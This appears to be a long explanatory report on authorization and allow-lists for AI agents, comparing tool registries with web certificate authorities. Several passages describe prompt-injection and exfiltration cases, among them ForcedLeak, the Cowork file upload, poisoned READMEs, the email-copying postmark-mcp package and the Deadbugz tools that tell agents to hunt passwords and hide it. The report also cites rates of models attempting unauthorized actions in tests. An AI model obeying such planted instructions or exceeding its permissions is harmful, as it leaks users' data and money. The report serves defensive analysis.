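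Such checks matter more for companies that use low-cost models. In a related test by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for 15 leading models.

Even a list of approved accounts doesn't establish that the clerk wanted a particular payment. If an email asked the agent to pay a genuine invoice a second time, the tool, account and amount would all pass the checks, and the company would pay twice. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, therefore requires separate authorization for each sensitive value, the exact effect of the action, and the decision to act at all. An email can supply evidence for a payment but can't trigger one, and each authorization to act works only once.

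Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized actions in 400 test runs on programming tasks, and 231 of those runs ended with the task safely completed. The clerk's company could similarly issue one payment capability for each invoice she had approved. This would prevent the duplicate payment, but she would have to approve every invoice.

### Who writes the policy

All these designs need somebody to write the rules. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that AgentCap can't make up for a policy that is too permissive or trusts the wrong source. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long Portico's contracts take to write. A small firm with a part-time IT contractor may have nobody who can write a policy or a contract. Users might not do much better, since most people in Yan's study put off the decision by telling the agent to ask them later.

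Supporters can reply that there are far fewer kinds of action than sources. AgentCap's banking policy covers 11 capabilities, while a public registry may list hundreds of thousands of tools and agents. The company that sells the payment software could write one policy for all its customers. The clerk's firm would need to maintain only its supplier records, which it has to do anyway. But the software company would become a central authority, and one careless rule could expose every customer.

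Software can also find some mistakes in a policy before anyone uses it. AgentCap includes a program that checks for dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading private data and sending messages outside. In a customer-service policy, it found two contradictory rules that prevented the agent from ever using its permission to delete a customer. But such a program can't detect a wrong account in a company's supplier records.

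An AI model could write the policy instead, but the early results are mixed. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a model writes a policy for each task. With GPT-4o, the two systems blocked attacks about equally well, but under attack Progent completed 60% of tasks and AgentCap 75%. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model expected, so they blocked legitimate calls.

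A model that writes policies could also be a target for prompt injection, so Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of a policy should come from a model. CaMeL and Chrome are less strict. They let a model write the plan or judge which websites are relevant, provided it hasn't yet read untrusted content.

### False statements

Capabilities can't make a source's statements true. If the currency service publishes a wrong rate, the agent will pay the intended supplier the wrong amount, even though every token and label is correct. The damage is limited because the money goes to a company that the clerk knows and can ask for a refund.

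The protection is much weaker when the agent's job is to give advice. If the clerk asks which of five suppliers is cheapest, a false price on one website could change the answer. The agent takes no action that a policy could block, and the clerk may sign a contract based on its answer.

A thief who can't get a false bank account number into a payment through the agent can still try to get it into the supplier records. The agent that pays invoices should therefore have no capability to edit those records, and the employee who edits them should call the supplier before changing an account. One call per change would be enough, no matter how many payments followed.

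## Whether an approved source is a safe one

When an account number changes, someone can call the supplier to check it. By contrast, an administrator who puts a source on an allow-list usually checks it once, before any employee's agent has used it, and the approval lasts until somebody withdraws it.

Defenders of allow-lists think a single check by an administrator removes most of the risk, because a competent reviewer would reject most bad sources. Critics answer that the administrator has approved only a name or an address, while the danger lies in the text a source carries, the functions it offers and the changes its owner makes later.

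The defenders can point to the weaknesses a reviewer would find. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the listings of all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353 of them for known patterns of weakness. After correcting for the scanner's false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% had a serious weakness, most often because they were open to the network without authentication. A careful administrator could reject these at the start. The clerk could not avoid them by picking popular tools, because a project's number of GitHub stars had almost no relation to its number of weaknesses. The scan found no openly malicious instructions in any tool's description, though it would have missed disguised ones. So review at the time of approval would mostly catch careless mistakes.

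The critics rely on cases in which the approval was reasonable, or at least ordinary, and the source did harm anyway.

### An approved address with a new owner

Salesforce's Agentforce product lets companies build agents that work with the customer records they keep in Salesforce's software. Salesforce kept a list of sites from which the user's browser could load images. One domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025).

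Salesforce had approved a domain as a destination for data, assuming it would always own the domain. When it no longer did, researchers at the firm Noma Security registered the domain and received test data there, as Willison explains in *ForcedLeak*, which is also Noma's name for the flaw. Text that a stranger had entered in a sales-inquiry form could make the agent send customer records to the domain. Salesforce's software did not stop the transfer because the domain was still on the approved list.

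Noma reported the problem on July 28, 2025. Salesforce regained control of the domain and checked the rest of the list, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. On September 8 it also began enforcing a second list, which limits the addresses the agent itself may generate or call. Salesforce thus responded to a failed list with a stricter one, which lends some support to using lists. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, each customer's administrators must add the outside domains their agents need. They therefore have to monitor those domains too.

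The clerk's company could have the same problem if a small supplier closed and let its domain lapse. Whoever bought the domain could publish new bank details on a website the company still approved.

Lists of MCP servers probably collect dead entries quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of working remote servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. Not every dead server has an expired domain, but administrators have little reason to remove an entry that nobody uses, so they may not notice when a domain expires.

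Servers also change hosts. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had done so while keeping their registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. An allow list that identifies servers by address would block a server that had moved, but one that identifies them by name would still allow it.

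### An approved service with too many functions

In ForcedLeak, the owner of the approved address had lost control of it, but Claude Cowork leaked files through an address that Anthropic still owned. Cowork needs Anthropic's API, which programs use to reach the company's models, so the API was on Cowork's list of permitted destinations. But that address also accepts file uploads for any Anthropic customer's account.

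Outsiders reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account. The virtual machine around the agent worked as designed, but the software that enforced the list of approved destinations checked only where the files were going and let the upload through.

Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to treat its list as a filter on destinations. It now considers each entry a "capability grant" that covers every function anyone can reach through the approved domain. To fix the problem, it runs a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic, inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes only requests that carry that machine's own session token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's.

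Large shared services are especially exposed to this problem, and they are easy for an administrator to approve because they are well known. Suppose the clerk's company approves a cloud-storage site so that her agent can fetch invoices. Unless the company also restricts which accounts the agent may use, it has approved uploads to a stranger's folder on the same site.

### An approved service that carries strangers' text

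An administrator can inspect a connector thoroughly without knowing what text it will deliver. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks and then loads a project's README, the introductory file that the project's owner writes. If someone has planted instructions in that file, those instructions reach the model through an approved tool.

The damage from a compromised tool depends on what else the connector can do. The NSA notes that users gave the GitHub MCP server blanket access, which could cover their private projects and public ones. A compromised tool could therefore copy private material into a public project. A list of permitted destinations would not stop this, because the data never leaves GitHub.

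Internal sources can carry dangerous text too. After the exercise in which an Anthropic employee ran a malicious prompt from an email, staff shared the prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so staff added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### An approved tool that changes

The program postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its first 15 versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer, according to the security firm Koi. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also dates the change to that version. An administrator could have read all the code of the previous version and found nothing wrong.

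Postmark had not published any MCP server on npm at the time, and the package was an impostor that used Postmark's name. A strict review in which an administrator checked the publisher would have rejected the package from the start, so the case also gives the defenders some support.

Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organizations were using the package, which would mean between 3,000 and 15,000 copied emails a day. It had no direct evidence for either estimate. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

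Users of postmark-mcp had to install a new version before the tool could harm them, but the operator of a remote server can change it without sending anyone a new file. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes such a server, which offered tools for formatting and summarizing text. The tools behaved normally for the first three uses, so a reviewer who tried each one once would have approved both. After the third use, the server returned new descriptions that contained instructions for the agent to look for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user.

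In August 2026, one GitHub account proposed adding this server, or files connected with it, to other people's projects 23 times within 74 minutes. None of the projects had merged the change when Fogel checked, so human review may have worked here, although Fogel doesn't say why the projects refused.

Sometimes the software that records the approval is at fault. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, attached a user's approval to the name of an MCP entry. Anyone who could edit a shared project could later change the entry's command, and Cursor would run it without asking again. Cursor's developers fixed this within two weeks, and the editor now asks again after any change to the entry, even an added space.

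Harmless changes are much more common than these attacks, which makes the attacks harder to spot. Kraishan found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version had changed their description, packages or address. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Much of the gap arises because Kraishan's figure leaves out 12,743 servers that had published only one version. Including them lowers the figure to 21%, close to the 19% that Bharti measured over the full 89 days, although Kraishan's data cover a longer period.

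If a company's 20 approved servers resembled the registry as a whole, two or three of their listings would change in a month, which one person could easily review. But the registry does not record the descriptions of individual tools, which the model reads. *MCPEvol-Bench* compared the tools themselves and found that 54.6% of the tools in the servers' first versions had changed or disappeared by the latest version. An administrator who watched only the registry would miss many of these changes.

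### Why OpenAI checks pages instead of sites

OpenAI faced a narrower version of the dispute when it had to decide which links ChatGPT could open by itself. A web address can contain data as well as a destination. If an agent opens an address that ends with the clerk's account number, the site's owner can read the number in the logs, even if the page is blank.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites would not be enough. Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start at an approved site and end at an attacker's. A strict list would also set off frequent false alarms, and people would learn to click through the warnings, as many users of early browsers did.

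OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. It has a crawler, a program that finds public pages much as a search engine does, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. When the agent wants to open an address automatically, ChatGPT looks for it in the crawler's index:

- If the index contains that exact address, the agent may open it.
- If not, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

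An address that was public before the agent used it is unlikely to contain the clerk's account number. The index is in effect still a central allow-list, but each entry covers a single page, and nobody has to judge whether the site is reputable. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets instead limit the agent to whole sites that suit the task.

The agent can still reveal a little by its choice of page. If an attacker persuades it to choose among N public pages according to something private, each visit can reveal at most:

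log₂ N bits

An agent's choice of which of 32 pages to open can reveal up to five bits, roughly one letter of the alphabet. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an independent security researcher points out this remaining leak, which OpenAI also acknowledges, but calls OpenAI's URL check a significant improvement. The researcher suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. The researcher also worries that some OpenAI products might not use the check, since the company's Mac and iPhone apps lacked an earlier version.

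OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak data through an address, not that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions. A supplier's public web page could pass the check even if it listed a false account number. The check would probably have caught ForcedLeak, because no crawler could have seen an address made from a company's private records. It would not have stopped the Cowork leak, because the upload address was ordinary and the files were sent separately from it.

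Anthropic uses a similar rule in its Claude chat product. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Claude was supposed to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. In practice, it could also follow links on the pages it opened, and the researcher Ayush Paul used this to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following those links. This makes Claude safer but less useful for browsing.

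### Which repairs would have worked

Companies can repair an allow-list in several ways, but each repair would have stopped only some of these attacks:

| Repair | ForcedLeak | Cowork | Poisoned README | postmark-mcp | Deadbugz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for expired domains | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Approve one exact version | No | No | No | Yes, if older than 1.0.16 | No |
| Approve exact addresses or accounts, not whole services | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
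| Inspect text before the model reads it | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
| Ask again when a tool's description changes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Watching domains is the easiest of these, since software can look up every expiry date once a day. But it can't detect a break-in at a website the supplier still owns.

Approving an exact version works well for a tool on the company's own machines, but it doesn't guarantee that the tool will keep behaving the same way. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks without changing their versions. Seven began to give different responses anyway, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. A version number covers a tool's own code, but not necessarily the other packages it loads or the online data it uses.

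Chen and colleagues propose checking what a tool does instead of its label. Their system records a trusted copy's responses to a set of test inputs. Later it sends the tool a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the responses. In a trial with substituted tools, this reduced the number of affected agent tasks from 15 of 16 to nine. Two substitutes always passed because none of the test inputs revealed the difference. The method would also have missed postmark-mcp, which sent every email correctly but also copied it to someone else.

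Narrower entries respond directly to the critics' main complaint. GitHub's allow-list can already restrict a remote server to one exact address. But an address doesn't show whose account will receive the data, so Anthropic had to build software that examines each request. Anthropic warns that such custom parts are often the weakest. In the Cowork case, its own proxy failed, while the widely used virtual-machine software did not.

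Anthropic can inspect content by running a small, fast model over a tool's output before Claude reads it. This adds some delay, but it is the only fix in the table aimed directly at text written by strangers. It will also miss some attacks. For example, a classifier that looks for hidden instructions won't catch a polite email giving a fraudulent new bank account, because the email contains no hidden instructions.

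Software can keep a fingerprint of each tool's description, much as hash rules do for ordinary programs, and ask for a new approval when the description changes. Fogel recommends this. Bharti recommends that auditors similarly re-examine a server whenever the short description in its registry entry changes. Bharti also tested rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often in the past. This method found only about a fifth of the existing servers whose registry descriptions changed next, and it could not rank new servers.

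ChatGPT already has a version of this control for companies. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says administrators must verify a server before publishing it to employees and can later refresh its list of tools. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *MCP App updates / notification* cites documentation that ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the approved tools. The reply adds that administrators aren't notified when an update needs their review, so employees may run into errors until an administrator reviews it.

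The snapshot covers the tools' descriptions, not their behavior. According to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, another thread on the forum, the agent's calls still go to the live server. The operator of the clerk's invoice reader could therefore start keeping copies of her invoices without changing the description. OpenAI puts more weight on convenience in its public plugin directory, where eligible changes to an approved server go live once they pass automated checks.

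### How much of the case for lists survives

Administrators keep most of their control over tools that run on the company's own machines. They can check who published an invoice reader, for example, approve one version of it, and hold back each update until someone has examined it. Either checking the publisher or examining the updates would have protected a company from the malicious package postmark-mcp.

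Approval gives less assurance for remote services, because the administrators can't see the code and the operator can replace it at any time. Anthropic advises treating remote tools from outside its directory as untrusted and trying them on fake data first. Deadbugz suggests the trial should last longer than a few calls. The currency-rate service is a fairly safe exception, since it receives no private data and its rates are easy to check. The critics are almost entirely right about the mailbox, since anyone can put text in it.

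None of these cases weakens the argument that a central authority can withdraw an approval quickly. On August 27, 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that it had cut off Drift, a connected app from the firm Salesloft, after a security incident. By the next day, it had disabled every Salesloft connection. By contrast, users of postmark-mcp had to discover the problem and remove the program themselves.

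Nobody can yet say whether approval removes "most" of the risk. Researchers demonstrated ForcedLeak and the Cowork leak, Fogel reports no victims of Deadbugz, and Koi guessed at the number of organizations affected by postmark-mcp. To settle the question, let a be the yearly losses that companies with a list suffer through approved sources, and u the losses they would have suffered through the sources it blocks. The list then removes this share of the risk:

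u / (u + a)

If u is $9 million and a is $1 million, the list removes 90% and its defenders are right. If the figures are reversed, it removes only 10%.

Companies could measure *a* from their own investigations if they recorded whether the source was on the list, when someone approved it and what had changed since. They can't observe *u*, because a blocked source does no damage. The nearest substitute would be a trial in which teams chosen at random get a list months before the others. Serious losses are rare, so one company might wait years for a clear result, but GitHub or a large insurer could combine the records of many customers.

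## What certificate authorities show about compromise at the center

When Salesforce cut off Drift, the central authority was sound and an app it had approved had failed, but the authority itself can also fail. Registries of agent tools are too new to have much history of such failures, but the web has depended on central approval since the 1990s, and several of its certificate authorities have failed publicly.

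### How a browser decides that a website is genuine

When the clerk opens her bank's website, her browser has to confirm that it has reached the bank and not someone intercepting the connection. The site identifies itself with a certificate, a small file that links its name to a cryptographic key. An organization called a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the name, then signs the certificate to vouch that the key belongs to that site.

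Keys come in pairs. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The browser uses them to follow a chain:

1. The bank's site sends its certificate and the certificate of the intermediate authority that signed it.
2. The browser checks the signature on the bank's certificate with the intermediate's public key, and the signature on the intermediate's certificate with the key of a root authority.
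3. It looks for that root in its root store, the list of certificate authorities that a browser or operating system accepts.
4. It checks that the name and dates are right, and that the site holds the private key that matches its certificate.

Authorities normally keep their root keys offline and do their daily signing with intermediate keys, which are easier to replace.

A root store is an allow-list of certificate authorities, which in turn approve websites. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, run the most important root stores. None of these companies could examine every website, so they choose the authorities and rely on them to check websites' names.

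The system is weak because any accepted authority can vouch for almost any site. Even if the bank bought its certificate from a careful company, the clerk's browser would accept one for the same name from any other authority in its root store. One bad authority can therefore endanger everyone, as the internet company Cloudflare points out in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Each authority added to the root store raises the chance that at least one will fail.

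A bank can publish a record naming the authorities that may issue certificates for its domain. Honest authorities check this record before issuing a certificate, but an intruder who has broken into another authority can ignore it.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services. In 2011 an intruder took over its systems. The security firm Fox-IT investigated, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs what happened.

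The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17 and then moved into its office network. The servers that issued certificates were in a highly secured room, on a part of the network that nobody could reach directly from the internet. By July 1 the intruder had reached them by tunneling through other DigiNotar computers, and could operate them by remote desktop without entering the room.

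The intruder still needed the private keys, which were stored in a separate device. Staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. DigiNotar had almost no records of when they had done so, but some servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, so the keys those servers used must have been active. The intruder made his first attempts on July 2 and issued his first false certificate on July 10.

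DigiNotar had a daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on July 19, they found certificates that nobody had ordered. Over the next eight days they found and revoked more, and by the end of July they believed the incident was over. But they had missed one of the certificates, which covered every Google subdomain, including Gmail. *Operation Black Tulip*, a commentary from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticizes DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities about the attack.

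Large-scale use of the Google certificate began on August 4. The attackers probably corrupted the address records that internet providers in Iran used, so that people who tried to open Gmail reached a false copy or had their traffic intercepted. Many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server received checks on the Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't run the check.

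DigiNotar's server initially treated false certificates as valid if the company had not yet discovered them. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to approve only certificates on a list of known good ones. This in effect revoked all the remaining false certificates, including any that nobody had found.

A Gmail user in Iran exposed the attack. On August 28 he posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked him from Google's site. Chrome ran a check on certificates for Google's own sites that the standard did not require, and the false certificate failed it. By the time he posted, 49 days had passed since the first false certificate, and more than three weeks since the large-scale interception began. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

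Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not say whether there were more. DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and he had tampered with them. Suspicious entries still gave some evidence of what he had done, but investigators could not infer from a clean log that he had done nothing. Revoking individual certificates was therefore not enough, and DigiNotar itself had to be removed from the root stores.

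On September 3 the Dutch government announced that it no longer trusted DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted the company then removed it. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20. The government took longer to stop using DigiNotar's certificates. DigiNotar revoked those for government services on September 28. It revoked most of the rest on November 1 but left in place those used by the tax administration, which had taken extra precautions.

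The DigiNotar case gives some support to both sides of the argument about central control. Ordinary users could do very little to protect themselves, according to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, and only the browser makers and DigiNotar could stop the attack for everyone. But a user noticed the attack before DigiNotar or the root store operators did, with the help of one browser that checked whether Google's certificates were the expected ones.

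### How Certificate Transparency works

In 2011 Google could not look up which certificates other companies had issued in its name. The attack on DigiNotar helped motivate Certificate Transparency, a system that makes such certificates public. Some researchers wanted to replace certificate authorities with independent observers, as in the projects Perspectives and Convergence, but the main browsers kept the authorities and added public logs.

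A certificate now usually goes through these steps:

1. Before it issues a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs, which independent organizations run.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed period, typically a day.
3. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it has timestamps from at least two logs.
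5. Programs called monitors read the new entries and alert the owner of a domain when a certificate for it appears.

A log is append-only, which means that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without being caught. It achieves this with a Merkle tree. The log first computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each certificate, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint is left. With four certificates, whose fingerprints are h₁ to h₄, that last fingerprint is:

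R = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

The log signs R and publishes it. Suppose someone wants proof that the third certificate is in the log. The log gives her h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). She computes h₃ from the certificate itself, combines it with h₄, combines the result with H(h₁, h₂), and checks that she gets R. If the certificate were missing, the log would have no values that made the sum come out right. For n certificates, the proof needs this many fingerprints:

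log₂ n, rounded up

A log of a billion certificates needs only 30. At 32 bytes each, the proof is less than a kilobyte long.

A similar calculation shows that the log has kept its old entries. If it adds four more certificates, whose combined fingerprint is S, the new signed value is:

R′ = H(R, S)

Anyone who saved R can request S from the log and check the result. If the operator had altered any of the first four certificates, the left half of the tree would no longer be R, and the check would fail.

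These proofs don't prevent a dishonest log from showing one version of its records to a victim and a different one to everyone else, because each version would pass its own checks. To catch this, monitors in different places have to compare the values they receive. A timestamp is also only a promise, which a log could break. That is one reason to require timestamps from two logs, since an attacker would then need to corrupt both logs as well as an authority.

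A log makes a false certificate visible but can't stop an authority from issuing it, so somebody still has to notice it and have it blocked. If Certificate Transparency had existed in July 2011, Google could have seen the false certificate within about a day of its issue, more than three weeks before the mass interception started. If the intruder had kept the certificate out of the logs, browsers would have rejected it.

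### Symantec, which was too big to drop at once

In September 2015 Google found in the public logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during a test. Starting in June 2016, Google required Symantec to log every new certificate.

In January 2017 an outside researcher used the logs to find more improper Symantec certificates. Symantec had let several partner companies check applicants on its behalf without supervising them properly. Google put the number of doubtful certificates at 30,000 or more, while Symantec said only 127 were wrong.

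The browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar within days. They could not remove Symantec as quickly because it had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015. If Chrome had rejected them all at once, its users would have lost access to a large part of the web, and many would have learned to click through the warning. Google removed Symantec in two stages. In April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it rejected the rest. Mozilla postponed its own last step because more than 1% of the million most popular sites had still not replaced their certificates. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

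About 21 months passed between the researcher's report and Chrome's final removal of trust in Symantec's certificates. The delay was tolerable because most of the certificates were genuine and no attacker was known to be using the improper ones. If an intruder had held Symantec's keys, the browser makers would have had to choose between breaking a large part of the web and leaving users exposed.

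### Removing an authority by date

Google has since found a gentler way to remove an authority: keep accepting its old certificates but refuse new ones. Google (2024) announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued by the American company Entrust after November 11, 2024. Mozilla took similar action, and Entrust arranged to keep supplying its customers with certificates by using another authority, SSL.com, according to Cloudflare.

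Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* describes the same treatment for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome rejects a certificate from either authority if its earliest signed timestamp is later than July 31, 2025. The timestamp comes from a public log, so an authority can't evade the deadline by backdating a new certificate. A company that still needs one of these authorities for its internal network can override Chrome's decision on its own machines by installing the root certificate itself.

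Google complained that these authorities had repeatedly violated the rules and had not kept their promises to improve. Nobody had broken into them. Google's policy requires an authority to bring users enough value to justify the risk of including it, so an authority with few customers has less room for error. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a practitioner's commentary, treats the removals as another instance of a familiar problem.

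Removal by date works only if the certificates issued before the cutoff are sound. It would not have helped with DigiNotar, because the false certificates were already in circulation.

Mozilla also stops trusting old roots, even when the authority has done nothing wrong. Its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* policy ends trust in a root for websites once the root's key is more than 15 years old, because older keys have had more time to leak. An authority that wants to stay in the root store has to submit a root with a new key.

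### What happened when nobody was watching

Millions of devices look up website addresses through Cloudflare's service at the internet address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address.

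All 12 certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs one of those logs and sells a monitoring service that alerts customers to this kind of mistake, but it didn't notice the certificates for more than 18 months. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates that named an internet address instead of a domain. Cloudflare also had so many certificates of its own that it could not review all the alerts by hand, so it had not switched them on for all its domains. After someone raised the problem on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025, Cloudflare's staff misfiled two direct reports about it. They started to investigate only on September 3, when they saw a message on a public mailing list.

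The response was much faster than the discovery. Microsoft, whose root store included Fina, began blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Android, Apple, Chrome and Mozilla had never accepted Fina by default, so their users were safe. Cloudflare has found no sign that anyone misused the certificates. Fina said it destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare cannot verify this.

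Even the discovery of Fina's certificates depended on luck, in that Fina happened to have logged them. Most programs that look up addresses, unlike browsers, don't require a certificate to be in the logs, so the certificates would have worked in those programs without any public record.

### eMudhra and the software outside the browser

The most serious recent failure came to light on October 17, 2026, when a researcher known as Wayne reported that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate authorities belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all trusted the roots above those authorities, so anyone could have issued a certificate for any website.

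A private key of this kind should be a random 384-bit number. The researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight keys in under a second and found that none was larger than 255 and one was the number 4 (Helme, 2026, *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*). A certificate contains the public key, and a computer can calculate the public key for any private key, so an attacker needed only to try the numbers up to 255 until one matched.

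Markovic (2026) reports in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that, according to eMudhra, a faulty script created a second, weak set of keys in April 2025, with labels similar to those of the proper keys. Another authority, Sectigo, then signed certificates for all eight intermediates, giving them another route into the root stores. The certificates had been public for about 18 months before anyone noticed.

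The browser makers' central control worked well here. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) gives the time of Wayne's report as 18:05 UTC. By 19:45, Chrome had blocked the six intermediates that could sign website certificates, and by 22:59 Firefox had too, according to MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*. Users didn't have to update or restart anything. Apple followed two days after the report and Microsoft after three.

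The logs contained no certificates from the eight intermediates, and the main browsers reject any certificate that has not been logged. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a page set up for people dealing with the incident, concludes that nobody could have used the keys to attack users of Chrome, Edge, Firefox or Safari. Fox-IT could not draw a similar conclusion from an empty log at DigiNotar, because the intruder controlled the log.

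For other software, the answer is unknown. Many programs don't require certificates to be logged, and many never check whether an authority has revoked one. Some have their own copy of a root store, which changes only when someone installs an update. The page lists separate updates for the command-line tool curl, the Go programming language, Node.js and the package of root certificates that many Python programs use. Updates for two of the listed products were still pending. On October 30, Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) was still tracking how much of the internet remained exposed.

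This matters for AI agents because developers often write them in Python or for Node.js. In the days after Wayne's report, the clerk's browser would have refused a forged copy of the currency-rate service, but her agent might have accepted it, because its software could have been running on a server that nobody had updated for months. She would then have received the wrong rate without warning, over a connection the agent treated as secure.

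Blocking the eight intermediates caused hardly any disruption. eMudhra said that none of them had ever issued a certificate to a customer. Removing the root above them was more disruptive. Mozilla did so after several people had recovered the keys, and eMudhra estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public record of the incident, links to complaints that two Indian government websites would no longer load. eMudhra then left the global website certificate business, as Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. In November, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more of eMudhra's authorities had lost their certificates and that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust.

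### Correct certificates for the wrong people

An authority can also certify an impostor while following every rule. In late September 2026, attackers compromised the national domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). They changed the address records of well-known sites, which let them pass the usual test for control of a domain.

Let's Encrypt and ZeroSSL then issued valid certificates for domains such as google.com.gh and youtube.sl. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* uses the public logs to date the first certificates to September 22 and their revocation to September 26 and October 1. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* counts 32 certificates across the three top-level domains.

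Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the certificates and that Google searched the logs for other victims and blocked their certificates too. Google did not blame the authorities. It advises owners to monitor every domain they have, including unused ones, which are easy to forget. Salesforce, for example, forgot the expired domain on its list.

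The failures differ in what went wrong, and no single defense would have worked against all of them:

| Case | What failed | How it came to light | Time from first bad certificate or key to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | An intruder controlled the authority | DigiNotar's own test, then a user's warning from Chrome | 9 days for DigiNotar; 49 days for the public |
| Fina, 2024–2025 | Staff issued test certificates for someone else's address | Outsiders reading the public logs | More than 18 months |
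| eMudhra, 2025–2026 | The authority generated weak keys | A researcher checking a public database | Nearly 18 months |
| National domains, 2026 | Attackers controlled the domains' address records | Google learned of it within days and used the logs to find other victims | About a week |

These cases became known because somebody looked, so they don't show how often authorities fail. But they suggest that slow discovery does more harm than slow removal. Fina's certificates and eMudhra's keys went unnoticed for a year and a half, and browser makers blocked them within hours or days of learning about them.

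### Lessons for lists of agent sources

A company that accepts tools from several outside registries has built something like a root store. Suppose the clerk's company lets agents use any tool approved by at least one of five registries. An attacker can then reach her agent by deceiving only the worst registry, even though her invoice reader may come from the best one.

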